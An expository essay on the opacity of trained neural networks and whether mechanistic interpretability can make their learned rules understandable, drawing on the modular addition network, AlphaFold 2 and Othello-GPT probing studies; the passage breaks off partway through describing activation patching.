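# Can the rules a trained model has learned be understood well enough to trust it?

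## Trained models and what their makers know about them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them against examples until the function gives good answers. People then use the finished network to predict the shape of a protein, pick out a tumour on a scan or write text. The network's makers can read every weight, but they usually can't say what rule the network has learned. Machine learning researchers and philosophers of science disagree about whether anyone can work out the rule, and about how much knowing it matters for trusting the network.

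The *learned rule* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that training has fixed in the weights, together with the steps the network uses to compute it. The definition includes the steps because two networks can give the same output on every input tried so far but compute it differently, and so may give different outputs on a new input.

### How training sets the weights

Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. A formula, the loss, turns the mismatch into one number L, which is larger the worse the output. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the rate at which L would change if w changed slightly, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

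new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. This procedure, called gradient descent, needs many repetitions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small network to add, using 40,000 steps of a refined version of gradient descent. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that the main training stage of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein structure predictor, ran through about 10 million samples in roughly a week.

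The makers choose the architecture (which operations the network performs, in what order, with how many weights), the data and the objective, which is what the loss measures. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives a similar list for predictive models in science, where people supply the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success. Neither list includes the learned rule. Gradient descent accepts any setting of the weights that lowers the loss, and the addition network's objective did not concern the method of adding.

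A model's architecture can greatly narrow the rules it might learn. The distances among any three points must satisfy the triangle inequality, so Jumper and colleagues arranged some of AlphaFold's operations around triangles of amino acids. But they also report that the network forms hydrogen bonds correctly without a scoring term for them. To see how it arrived at a structure, they had to experiment on the trained network, freezing its weights and training extra modules to read an intermediate structure out of each of its 48 main blocks.

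Access to the weights doesn't close this gap. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, point out that one could write out a language model as an enormous formula and still be unable to explain its behaviour in a given context. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives a smaller example, predicting the mathematics grades of Portuguese pupils. Its linear model predicts 10.46 for a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese and adds 0.77 for each point above that average, so each number in the model means something about pupils. A three-layer neural network that uses all the recorded attributes predicts better, with a mean squared error of 8.9 against 16.0. But a high value for one of its weights may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other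 weights. Philosophers call this opacity.

### A transformer in outline

The addition network is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and AlphaFold 2 has components of the same kind. A transformer takes a series of items, such as words or numbers, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In the addition network, the items are the two numbers to add and an equals sign. Each vector has 128 entries, and the network outputs its answer at the position of the equals sign.

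Information about the two numbers therefore has to reach that position, and attention moves it there. For each position, the network computes a weight for every position it can draw on, then adds a weighted blend of their information to the position's own vector. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position's vector separately. Attention and the MLP together make up a layer, and large models stack dozens of layers. At the end, the network converts the last position's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score.

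The network's *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They differ for every input, whereas the weights stay the same once training is over. The addition network has one layer, four attention heads, 512 units in its MLP and 113 output scores, which comes to about 225,000 weights. The network is tiny by current standards, but it still has far too many weights to understand by reading them.

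### Two things that nobody designed

People say that nobody designed either the rule inside a trained network or the part of nature it models. Studying each is a separate task. Freiesleben and colleagues call the study of the model itself *model audit*, and the use of a model to learn about the world *scientific inference*. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known answers or standards, and may care about a single weight or about behaviour on inputs that never occur in reality. A scientist using the model to learn about the world has to trust it to some degree.

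The school grades example shows how different the tasks can be. To find out what mathematics grade goes with a given grade in Portuguese, Freiesleben and colleagues average the network's predictions over pupils with that Portuguese grade. They treat the network purely as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The result is a finding about pupils (an association, not necessarily a cause), and it doesn't describe the steps inside the network. Someone could also trace every step of a network that predicts grades badly and learn nothing about pupils. The tasks still interact, because Freiesleben and colleagues want several rounds of audit before a scientist relies on a model.

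### Addition modulo a prime

Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and elementary arithmetic gives the right answer for each. Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Early in training, it was right on every training pair, but its accuracy on the others stayed low and rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They found that the finished network adds by turning numbers into rotations of a circle. The task involves no natural phenomenon, so the only unknown is the rule the network learned, and researchers can check any proposed account of that rule against the network's behaviour on every possible input.

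### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, of which there are twenty standard kinds. Biologists write its *sequence* as a string of letters, one for each residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional *structure*, which heavily influences what the protein can do. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years. When Jumper and colleagues wrote, experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions with known sequences. A structure predictor computes the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence. In a blind competition in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the position of the chain's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more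 than 260 million predicted structures.

Along with the protein's own sequence, AlphaFold 2 receives a *multiple sequence alignment* (MSA), a table of related proteins from many organisms, with one protein in each row and matching positions in the same column. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fit, and natural selection then favours a change in the other that restores it. Over evolutionary time, the two columns come to vary together. *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* explains that this is a hint that the residues lie close together. Some other predictors replace the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences.

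AlphaFold 2 gives each residue in a predicted structure a score from 0 to 100, the *pLDDT*, which is its own estimate of how well that part of the prediction would agree with an experimental structure. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, treat a score above 70 as a sign of a generally correct backbone and a score above 90 as high accuracy, including the orientation of many side chains. They ran the system on nearly all human proteins, and 58% of residues scored above 70. Experimental structures covered 17% of residues at the time.

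For most proteins given to AlphaFold, the right answer is unknown, and for some it isn't even well defined. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an estimate that between 37% and 50% of residues in human proteins are disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. Those structures were determined under conditions that may differ from the conditions in a cell.

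So in the protein case both the network's rule and nature's are unknown, and the two are easy to confuse. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, describes its newer ESM models as a test of the hypothesis that training on the sequences of all life makes a model internalise the rules by which proteins fold and interact. In its announcement, it reports that researchers used the ESMFold2 predictor to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and that laboratory tests confirmed strong binding. These results are good evidence for the predictions, but much weaker evidence that the rule inside the network resembles the physics of folding. They also don't give biologists that rule in a readable form.

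### An argument for understanding

*Warrant* is the evidence or argument that entitles someone to expect a model to be right in a given range of cases, and the range of inputs for which there is warrant is the model's *domain of validity*. The case for understanding a model before relying on it has four premises:

1. Relying on a model where errors are costly requires warrant for the cases it will meet, including cases that nobody has tested.
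2. A record of success gives warrant only for cases like those tested.
3. Knowing the learned rule can extend warrant to untested cases.
4. People can know the learned rule well enough to do so.

If all four premises hold, the makers of a model for high-stakes use have good reason to work out its learned rule and a realistic chance of succeeding. They don't yet have proof that no other approach would work, because premise 3 allows for other ways of extending warrant.

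Premise 1 is hard to reject outright, since people mostly want a predictor for cases where they don't know the answer. Premise 2 depends on what "like" means. One clear reading, from statistics, is that the test cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, so the success rate on the tests estimates the future success rate. Freiesleben and colleagues assume this in the grades example, and even there they find the result trustworthy only for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 on a scale of 0 to 20, because few pupils fall outside that range.

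For proteins, it is doubtful that the test cases represent the ones people ask about. Large proteins, flexible ones and those in cell membranes are hard to study experimentally, so they are underrepresented in the archive that supplies the tests. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues note that AlphaFold makes confident predictions even for membrane proteins. That's encouraging, but the model also produces the confidence estimates, so someone has to establish that they are reliable for unfamiliar proteins too.

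Cases can also look alike to a person but differ in a way that affects the output of the learned rule. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which GPT-3, an early large language model, matched nine-year-old children on standard puzzles about another person's false beliefs. Another researcher then made small changes to the puzzles without altering the reasoning they required, and the performance of language models dropped sharply. GPT-3 did match the children on the original puzzles, but that gave little reason to expect success on puzzles that any human examiner would have counted as the same. Without some idea of how the model produced its answers, nobody could have predicted which changes would matter.

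This is the main reason to believe premise 3. Someone who knows that the addition network adds by a correct method, and that nothing else in the network interferes, can expect the right sum for an untested pair. With proteins, one must also know about nature, because even a perfect account of what AlphaFold computes would support a prediction only if proteins fold that way. Knowing the rule can also show that a model's domain of validity is smaller than it seemed. Jumper and colleagues measured a substantial loss of accuracy when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and they suggest that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape before refining it. If they are right, users should expect less accurate predictions for any protein with few known relatives, however well AlphaFold has done on others.

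Reliabilists deny that understanding is needed. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from computer simulations, which run through far more steps than a person could check. If justified belief required checking them all, hardly anyone would be justified in believing a computed result. Durán and Formanek name four grounds for belief that lie outside the computation: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the position to machine learning, holding that an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliabilist can grant that knowing the rule would help and still say that the other grounds suffice. On this view, one can know more about a model from outside than its past successes, which are all that premise 2 concerns.

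*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers what a professional should do when a system's output conflicts with their own judgement. Reliabilists advise deferring to whichever is more reliable, but in many high-stakes settings nobody knows which that is. More testing would answer this objection in some fields, but for cases that testing doesn't reach, reliabilists have to rely on robustness analysis and expert knowledge.

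Sceptics attack premise 4. Their philosophical argument starts from Paul Humphreys's definition, which Durán and Formanek quote, that a process is essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all the elements that matter to its justification. Premise 4 requires knowing only some of those elements, so sceptics still have to show that the part people can know is too small to extend warrant.

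A change in one team's priorities gives the sceptic some support. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover the computation inside a trained network from its weights and activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's mechanistic interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how networks work, and now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes inspecting their activations more urgent. The change suggests that it would be unwise to wait for a complete account of a large model, but it doesn't refute premise 4, which never required full understanding.

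## What counts as understanding a learned rule

Reading every weight in the addition network at one per second would take a little over 62 hours. The reader could then work out the network's answer to any sum by hand, but still wouldn't know that it adds by rotating around a circle. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe this as the reverse of ordinary science. Physicists look for mathematics to describe what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers start with the mathematics and do experiments to understand it.

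### Opacity with every weight in view

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. Sceptics appeal to a stronger condition, essential opacity, in which the person could never know them all.

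This makes opacity relative to a person and a time, so a network can be opaque to its makers when training ends and less opaque a year later. It also depends on which elements are relevant. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs to see and another finds trivial. Someone checking that a network's file copied correctly needs to know only its weights, but someone asking whether the network will add an untested pair of numbers correctly needs to know its method of adding, which no single weight reveals. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to tying opacity so closely to the observer and argues that some cases of opacity in machine learning don't arise from people's limitations at all.

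The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides the knowledge that would remove opacity into three kinds:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm that a program carries out.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of a particular run of the program, including the hardware and the input data.

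Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could discover that by studying the telescope's algorithms or code. Cosmologists knew what the software packages CLASS and CAMB were supposed to calculate, but they found coding errors only when they compared the two packages' results. A trained network mainly lacks functional transparency, even if it is small enough for its makers to trace how it computes an answer.

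In earlier work, Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down enough to examine each step. Creel replies that examining every step could take longer than a lifetime, and that a person who finished might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result. The addition network is small enough for a person to examine every step, but that person might still not see how the steps combine.

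In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard asks which properties of networks make them opaque. He calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and *training-opaque* if they can't say how its weights resulted from its training data. He takes a model that people find transparent, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules), adds one suspect property and checks whether the model becomes opaque.

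Søgaard argues that nonlinearity does not make neural networks opaque, though it is often blamed because many of their units change behaviour abruptly at a threshold. His example chains two such units. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. The second multiplies its input by 4 and adds 3 if that input is above 15, and otherwise leaves it alone. Together they return x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30, which is nonlinear but easy to follow. He also rules out continuous values and internal units with no assigned meaning as causes of opacity. He concludes that size is enough to cause inference-opacity, because a person can grasp that eight positive words in a film review outweigh four negative ones, but not how thousands of words weigh against one another. Training-opacity arises instead because networks learn from small batches of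 examples and the final weights depend on the order of the batches.

I don't think size alone can be right, though.

Anyone can say what a model with a million weights does if all the weights equal 1. A large model is hard to understand when no one knows of a pattern in its weights, as was true of the addition network until Nanda and colleagues found one. So a large network can stop being opaque once somebody finds a much shorter description of what it does. Merely shrinking the network is less promising because, as Søgaard points out, removing 95% of a million weights still leaves 50,000.

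### Four tests

An explanation gives a person understanding of a learned rule, over a stated range of inputs, to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. It is faithful, meaning that it describes the steps the model in fact takes.
2. It is complete, meaning that it leaves no part of the behaviour in question to unexplained components.
3. It is short enough for the person to grasp.
4. The person can use it to work out what the model would do if its input, or one of its parts, were different.

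*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a similar list (faithful, legible, and broad enough to carry over to new examples) and warns that a faithful account can be too large to understand. The fourth test comes from James Woodward, a philosopher of causal explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies that tradition to neural networks, where an account of a mechanism shows which parts produce a behaviour and therefore how someone could change it.

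Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful if the intermediate values it gives for each layer also closely match the model's activations at that layer on the inputs in question. A pocket calculator could be behaviourally faithful to the addition network, but it has no intermediate values that correspond to positions on a circle. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) draws the same distinction and adds that an explanation's quality depends on its user's goals and abilities.

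Researchers can test completeness by experiment. If someone claims to explain the network's sums using only some of its MLP units, a tester can replace the activations of all the other units with baseline values, such as those from unrelated sums, and check whether the answers stay right. If they do, *From Approximation to Emergence* counts the explanation as approximately complete, but only for the behaviour and replacement values tested. An explanation pared down to the fewest possible parts may still omit something that matters on rare inputs, which is a serious weakness if researchers wanted the explanation in order to learn about untested cases.

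Brevity matters because understanding is closely tied to compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. Length can mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. The length of a proof about the model is another measure.

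*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns part of the fourth test into an experiment on language models that explain their own answers. An observer sees a model's answer to a question, with or without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly different question. If the explanation is faithful, it should make the predictions more accurate. The experiment covers changes to the input, but testing changes to the model's parts requires experiments inside the model.

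All four tests can be met to different degrees. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can use a rougher account of it than someone who has to guarantee that behaviour, so a claim to understand a network means little without a stated range of inputs and level of precision.

### What a model computes, how, and where

The vision scientist David Marr described three levels at which a person can understand an information-processing machine. The *computational* level covers what the machine computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. In a neural network, the implementation is a long series of multiplications by the weights, running on a chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that people know essentially everything about this level.

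Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* uses an example to show that someone can understand a program at one level but not at another. A program can calculate a factorial, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, in at least two ways. A recursive program puts off all the multiplications until it has reached 1, whereas an iterative program keeps a running product. A user who knows what a factorial is understands both programs at the computational level without knowing which one is running. A technician could trace every signal in the chip and not realise that it was calculating factorials.

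The people who trained the addition network knew what it computed, because they had chosen the task, and they had every weight. But they didn't know its algorithm or which multiplications carried out each step. Someone who knows only about the rotations can explain why the answers are right but can't predict what would happen if a particular unit stopped working. Our understanding of AlphaFold 2 is incomplete even at the computational level. Its developers can state the goal, which is to output the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, but nobody can write down the function from sequences to structures that would achieve it.

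### Hard examples

A printout of every weight is faithful and complete, but it fails the test of brevity. It also fails the fourth test, because a reader can find out what a change would do only by redoing the arithmetic. Much of its detail doesn't affect what the network computes. Listing the 512 units of the addition network's MLP in a different order, along with their weights, gives a different printout of the same function. Søgaard notes that ten parameters allow more than 3.5 million equivalent orderings.

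Next, suppose that someone fills a table of 113 rows and 113 columns with random numbers from 0 to 112 and trains a network to reproduce it. Writing down the table takes about 87,000 bits (12,769 entries at roughly 6.8 bits each), and almost certainly no description is much shorter. The real addition table is the same size, but a single sentence describes it. A researcher might work out how the network stores and retrieves the random entries, but there is no rule behind them to understand. Discovering that there is no rule would still be useful, because users would know to expect nothing better than chance on entries the network hadn't seen in training.

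With a perfect simulator, a person could find out what a model would do with any input, or with any part removed, without understanding the model. The makers of every network already have such a simulator, because a copy of the network is one. This is why the fourth test requires the person to work out the answer from the explanation. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody would know how to find turbulence or temperature in it. A simulator also gives only one answer per run. That is enough for the 12,769 sums, but a protein of 100 residues has 20^100 possible sequences, about 10^130, so nobody could establish a general claim about a structure predictor by running it on all of them.

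Knowing a short rule that matches the model on 99% of inputs but uses different steps falls short of understanding the model. Such a rule is easy to grasp and usually right about new inputs of a familiar kind, but it doesn't show which inputs make up the other 1% or what the model does on them. In an experiment on medical insurance costs in *Faithful to What?* (2025), a simple linear model imitated a neural network's predictions closely, with a score of 0.92. It predicted the actual costs less well than the network did, because the small part of the network's behaviour that it missed was important to the network's accuracy.

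A rule can match all of a model's outputs and still not be faithful to how the model computes them. Adding two numbers and subtracting 113 whenever the total exceeds 112 gives the right answer to every sum, and so does rotating around a circle. The two accounts differ only in how they describe what happens inside the network, so deciding between them requires an experiment on the network's parts. The prediction test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* couldn't distinguish them. For these sums the difference hardly matters in practice, since anyone can check them all. But where most inputs remain untested, an unfaithful rule that has matched the model so far gives little more reason to trust the model on unfamiliar inputs than the model's own successes do.

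### Competing explanations of one network

Explanations that look good by these tests can still conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and explained the same model. Both explanations appeared valid, but their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set minimum conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It has to concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, give a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. To choose between explanations that meet these conditions, they draw up a list of virtues from the philosophy of science. One is *fruitfulness*, or success at predicting data that wasn't available when someone devised the explanation. Another is being *hard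 to vary*, which they define with a formula. An explanation E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is a measure of E's complexity. In other words, no small edit improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity. An account that needs a special exception for each awkward result does badly on this measure, because each exception adds complexity and fixes only one result.

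Philosophers disagree about whether a network's behaviour has a single right explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network that generalises contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations, and that researchers are trying to recover this explanation. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without treating any of these as the only correct level, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on whether a researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

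These positions are closer than they look. Descriptions of a network at different levels can all be faithful, just as one can truthfully describe a body in terms of organs or cells. But two accounts that contradict each other about the same step can't both be faithful, so pluralism doesn't settle the case of the two research teams. Neither position guarantees that people could understand the right explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the idea that they could a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and say that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

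### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists often want to understand a phenomenon with the help of a model that they don't understand. Sullivan argues that the opacity of neural networks isn't the main obstacle to this. Her argument has three main premises:

1. People can use a model to answer explanatory questions about a phenomenon without knowing how every part of the model works.
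2. The makers of neural networks know enough about them for this purpose.
3. Equally opaque networks provide different amounts of understanding, depending on how much evidence connects them to the phenomenon.

She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty* and concludes that this, rather than opacity, is what mainly limits understanding.

In support of premise 1, Sullivan discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid, and a counter moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds, the board is segregated. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model on a computer or with coins on a checkerboard. At first, the model gave only a *how-possibly* explanation, showing that mild individual preferences could produce segregation. It couldn't give a *how-actually* explanation of real cities until researchers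 had evidence that people's preferences do drive their moves. That evidence arrived years later and is still limited.

For premise 2, she points out that makers know how they trained and tested a network. They can also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output.

Premise 3 rests on a comparison of three networks. One detects melanoma from photographs, and doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer. Another, called deep patient, predicts 78 diseases from medical records. It is more accurate than its competitors, but much less is known about why its predictors are associated with the diseases. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that its predictions partly reflect doctors' decisions to order tests. The third network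 predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it reached 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both faces and orientation, but the network also relied on grooming and photographic conventions. Sullivan judges that the melanoma network provides the most understanding and the orientation network the least, although all three are equally opaque.

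The philosophers Räz and Beisbart reply that her conclusion holds only for a weak notion of understanding. Against premise 1, they say that a neural network isn't like a factorial program or Schelling's board. Nobody can state the rule for recognising handwritten digits in a line, as anyone can for factorials. There are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled a tiny fraction of them. Against premise 2, they object that a saliency map describes a network's behaviour only near one image. They add that some popular methods for making these maps failed tests of whether the map depends on the model and its training data at all. They accept that link uncertainty matters, but premise 3 doesn't show that opacity is harmless.

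Räz and Beisbart also argue that explaining a phenomenon requires something close to a how-actually explanation. A network that predicts well by relying on accidental correlations doesn't supply one. People who don't know why a network succeeds can't rule out that it relies on such correlations, so its opacity limits what they can explain with it. Räz and Beisbart allow that an opaque network can suggest hypotheses and reveal correlations, which gives some understanding of a subject without explaining it.

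This dispute is partly about the word "understanding", since both sides agree that opaque networks can suggest possible explanations and that actual explanations need more. The two sides substantively disagree about whether anyone can reduce link uncertainty without learning more about the model. Sullivan describes the link as evidence that connects the dependencies a model uncovers to those in the world. In Schelling's model, the dependency is obvious, so social scientists knew what to test. With the deep patient model, someone first has to find out which dependencies the network relies on. The suspicion about diabetes screening was itself a hypothesis about the learned rule. Even in the melanoma case, the medical evidence shows that appearance matters, but not that the network uses the medically relevant aspects of appearance.

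Räz and Beisbart have the better argument when the aim is to identify causes or mechanisms, but Sullivan's view does better when the aim is to find associations. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues learned how pupils' grades in two subjects are associated by averaging a network's predictions, without looking inside it.

However, opening the model wouldn't remove the need for a link. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) considers a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation. Accuracy measures how well the model's predictions match outcomes in the world, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model reaches its answers the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes. AlphaFold 2, for example, uses an alignment of related proteins' sequences,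 but a protein folding in a cell has no access to those sequences. A complete account of how the network uses the alignment would therefore not explain how the protein folds.

Oh and Jin agree with reliabilists that a good track record can justify believing a model's predictions, even if the model works quite differently from nature. That is enough for a biologist who only needs a protein's shape, but one who wants to know how the protein folds needs evidence from outside the model, such as an independent theory of folding or experiments on the protein itself.

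## When an internal state represents something

An account of a network's steps has to explain what the numbers in the middle of the computation stand for. To say that the addition network turns numbers into rotations of a circle, for example, is to say that some of its activations represent angles. Researchers who say that an internal state represents something may be making any of three claims:

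- The information is *decodable*, so someone who sees only the activations could work it out.
- The model *uses* the information, so its output would change if the activations carried different information.
- The state can be *wrong*, because there is something it stands for and it may fail to match it.

A tree's rings carry information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use that information, and the rings can't be wrong about the rainfall. A car's fuel gauge meets all three conditions because it carries information about the fuel level, the driver acts on it, and it can be wrong, as when a broken gauge shows half a tank but the tank is empty.

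### Two senses of the word

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) blames some of the confusion on the ambiguity of the word "representation". AI researchers and neuroscientists mostly use it in a *functional* sense, in which a pattern of activity represents something if it has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps to achieve a goal. Philosophers who study scientific models use a *relational* sense, in which a model represents its target if its features resemble, correspond to or denote the target's. In this sense, a scale model of a bridge represents the bridge even if nobody uses it.

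Decoding tests whether activations are related to something in the world, and experiments that change the activations test whether they have a function in the model. This report combines the two senses by counting a pattern of activations as a representation if it carries information about something and the model uses it to stand for that thing. A bad representation is still a representation of something, as Duede points out, so misrepresentation also needs a target.

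Duede's example of sliding from one sense to the other comes from materials science. Researchers trained a network to predict the energy of forming a compound from its elements. Its first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the field. Duede replies that each layer only transforms the one before it, which is no reason to think that the layer describes part of nature. A network's inputs and outputs denote real quantities, so the network as a whole represents its target. But Duede thinks scientists should treat it as a highly idealised model, most of whose parts have no meaning in terms of the target, unless they have evidence to the contrary. The best-known evidence of this kind comes from a board game.

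### Reading a board out of a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million games of random legal play. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the data contained no description of a board, colours or flipping.

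After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

They then looked for the board inside the network with *probes*, which are simple predictors trained to read a quantity off a model's activations. They froze the network, ran games through it, and recorded the activations x at one layer together with the true state of each square. On 80% of these pairs they trained a linear probe,

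p = softmax(Wx)

where W is a table of weights that gives a score each for black, white and empty, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They tested the probe on the remaining pairs. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% or so for probes on a network with random weights. Probes with a small hidden layer of their own did far better. At the best layer their error rate was 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network held a board, but in a nonlinear form.

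But a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the probe may have computed the board from a record of the moves. The comparison with an untrained network is a partial safeguard, because a probe that could compute the board itself should have succeeded there too. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another safeguard, *control tasks*, in 2019. The researcher gives each input symbol an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The network can't have learned them, so any success is due to the probe's own capacity to memorise. Subtracting accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real one gives the probe's *selectivity*. If selectivity is low, the probe's results are weak evidence about the network.

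Changing the labels removed most of the worry in the Othello case. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. The earlier linear probes had failed because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, in a combination that a weighted sum can't express. Some attention heads also alternated between the two players' moves, which is consistent with a network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours".

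Even a linear probe with a high score can mislead if the input gives away much of the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each score with a *floor*, which is what a predictor could achieve from a simple description of the input, and a *ceiling*, which is the best that anyone could do from the full input:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

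For Othello, the floor is 80% of squares correct, the score of a predictor that uses who placed each disc but ignores flipping. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. A linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the floor, so it provides no evidence that the network computes flips. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

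The same check undermined a different claim, that the language model Llama-2 has an internal map of New York City. A probe on the largest version predicted the locations of places there with an R² of 0.36 (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average). Garg got 0.33 using only the spelling of the places' names, many of which contain a borough or a number. The evidence for a map of the world was stronger, since the probe reached 0.91 and spelling alone reached 0.61.

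Other researchers have tried to find the board without training a probe on labelled positions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves and tested whether the board's layout could be matched to what the models had learned. Accuracy was as high as 99% in some cases.

### Changing the state

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to hearing someone call out legal moves during a game of Othello, then finding a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches the board exactly. The match suggests that the caller was using the seeds but doesn't prove it, because the seeds could be a by-product that doesn't affect the calls. The obvious test is to move a seed and listen to the next call.

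The simplest experiment of this kind is *ablation*, in which researchers replace activations with baseline values such as zeros or averages, as in the test of completeness. If accuracy falls, later parts of the network depended on those activations in some way. But accuracy can fall just because the later layers have never received such values. Ablating an important part also may not lower accuracy if another part makes up for the loss.

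*Activation patching* uses more natural values, taken from a second input. To find out which attention heads carry the second number in the addition network, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on 100 + 50, for which the answer is 37, and store its activations.
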